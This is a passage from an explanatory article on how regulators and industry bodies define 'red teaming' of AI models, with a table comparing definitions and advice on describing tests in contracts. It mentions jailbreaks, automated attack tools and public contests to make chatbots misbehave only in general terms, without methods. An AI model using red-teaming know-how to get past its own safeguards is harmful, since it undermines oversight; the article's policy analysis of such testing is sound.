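- an outside firm carries out a penetration test of the servers on which a model runs;
- members of the public compete to make a chatbot misbehave, with its maker's permission.

| Activity | NIST's cyber definition | Frontier Model Forum | 2023 executive order | CISA | 2026 trials glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
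| Stored prompts | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Automated attack tool | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer's bias probe | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Penetration test of servers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Public contest | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NIST's cyber definition requires an authorised group that emulates an adversary, so it excludes the customer. The automated tool and the contest may not qualify either, because they can involve attacks that don't imitate any particular attacker. CISA's wording excludes the company's own staff, however skilled, but would probably include the customer, who is independent. The trials glossary excludes the penetration test, which targets computers rather than the model's behaviour.

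The Forum's definition covers all five, as long as the customer's counting is methodical enough to be "structured". The executive order's definition probably does too, if the servers are part of the "AI system". Both would also cover much ordinary quality control, since a company that checks whether its chatbot gives the right opening hours is conducting structured testing to find flaws.

The customer's bias probe explains much of this looseness. Covering benign users means removing the attacker from the definition, which makes it hard to distinguish red teaming from other testing. One solution would be to define red teaming as a deliberate search for failures in which testers use each result to decide what to try next. That would include the automated tool, the penetration test, the contest, and the customer if she went on to try other jobs after seeing 45 male bosses. It would exclude the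 stored prompts and some careful bias testing with a fixed design, but "fairness audit" is already a good name for the latter.

### When a product "was red teamed"

Because the term covers so much, a company can truthfully announce it red teamed a model after an afternoon with crowdworkers or after months with specialists. Either way, a buyer learns nothing about harms that nobody looked for. Anthropic's 150 hours with biosecurity experts, for instance, helped assess weapons risks but had no bearing on gender bias. The announcement also doesn't mean the model passed, as the six exercises show.

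A red-teaming result applies to one version of one system. Microsoft's staff first tested GPT-4 without any of the company's safeguards. Because many risks depend on the application, they later tested Bing Chat with the safeguards in place and found new risks. A shop that builds its chatbot on a "red teamed" model therefore still has to test the chatbot.

CSET warned in 2023 that if regulators used "red teaming" for all AI testing without a common definition, their requirements would be "wide open for interpretation". The executive order put off part of this problem by asking federal agencies to write guidelines, but it lasted only about 15 months. According to CIO Dive, a newer US order from June 2026 sets up a review of AI models that is voluntary for companies. American buyers and the public still depend heavily on how each company describes its own tests.

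The EU's AI Act is slightly more definite. Mindgard reports that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones, to conduct and document "adversarial testing". The documentation is useful because a regulator can read what the testers did. But "adversarial" describes a jailbreak much better than it describes an innocent question that gets a hateful answer.

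Loose use of the term can also leave testers without legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that these protections might have to change as the definition does. A safe harbour written for security researchers may not cover a customer who probes a company's image generator for bias, even if the company would publicly call her work red teaming.

The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity of "red teaming" in a contract is to describe the test. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking which version the testers examined and with which safeguards, what threat they had in mind, who they were, how much time and access they had, and what happened to the findings. Wan and colleagues would add the criterion for harm and the program or person that applied it.

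Suppose the shop's supplier states that four outside testers, two of them psychologists, spent two weeks on the May version of its chatbot with the filters switched on. They played customers in distress, found six kinds of harmful reply and confirmed that the supplier had fixed four. This is less comforting than "our chatbot was red teamed", but the shop can act on it by asking about the other two faults, and can see that nobody tried to steal the order histories.
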